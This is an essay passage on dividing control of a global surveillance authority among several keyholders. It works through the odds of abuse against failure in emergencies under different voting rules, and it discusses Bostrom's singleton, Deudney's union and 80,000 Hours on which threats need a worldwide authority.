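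Dividing control among several keyholders avoids putting that much trust in one body. Suppose that five keyholders control a global surveillance system and that each has a 10% chance of going along with an attempted abuse. If they decide independently and all five must agree, only one attempted abuse in 100,000 will succeed. But if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency, all five will agree in only 59% of emergencies. If only three have to agree, the system will work in about 99% of emergencies, but roughly one attempted abuse in 117 will succeed. Any voting rule has to trade some protection against tyranny for some protection against disaster. The keyholders also may not decide independently, since an ideology that wins over one of them may win over the rest.

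Five keyholders with a fixed voting rule could still be a singleton, because Bostrom in 2004 required only "some kind of mechanism or decision procedure" for settling internal disagreements. The keyholders' vetoes protect people because they can stop the system from acting, but a deadlocked system cannot respond to an attack or stop a member from rearming. Deudney's union also divides control of nuclear weapons, and it goes further by letting its members leave.

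How much of this danger is worth accepting depends on which threats need a single worldwide authority. 80,000 Hours says it does not know how to weigh the risk of tyranny against the need for coordination, and suggests that researchers work out which threats individual states could handle on their own. If countries could stop engineered pandemics with better vaccines and protective equipment, for example, a global authority would have less reason to watch every laboratory, and a tyrant who captured it would gain less power.
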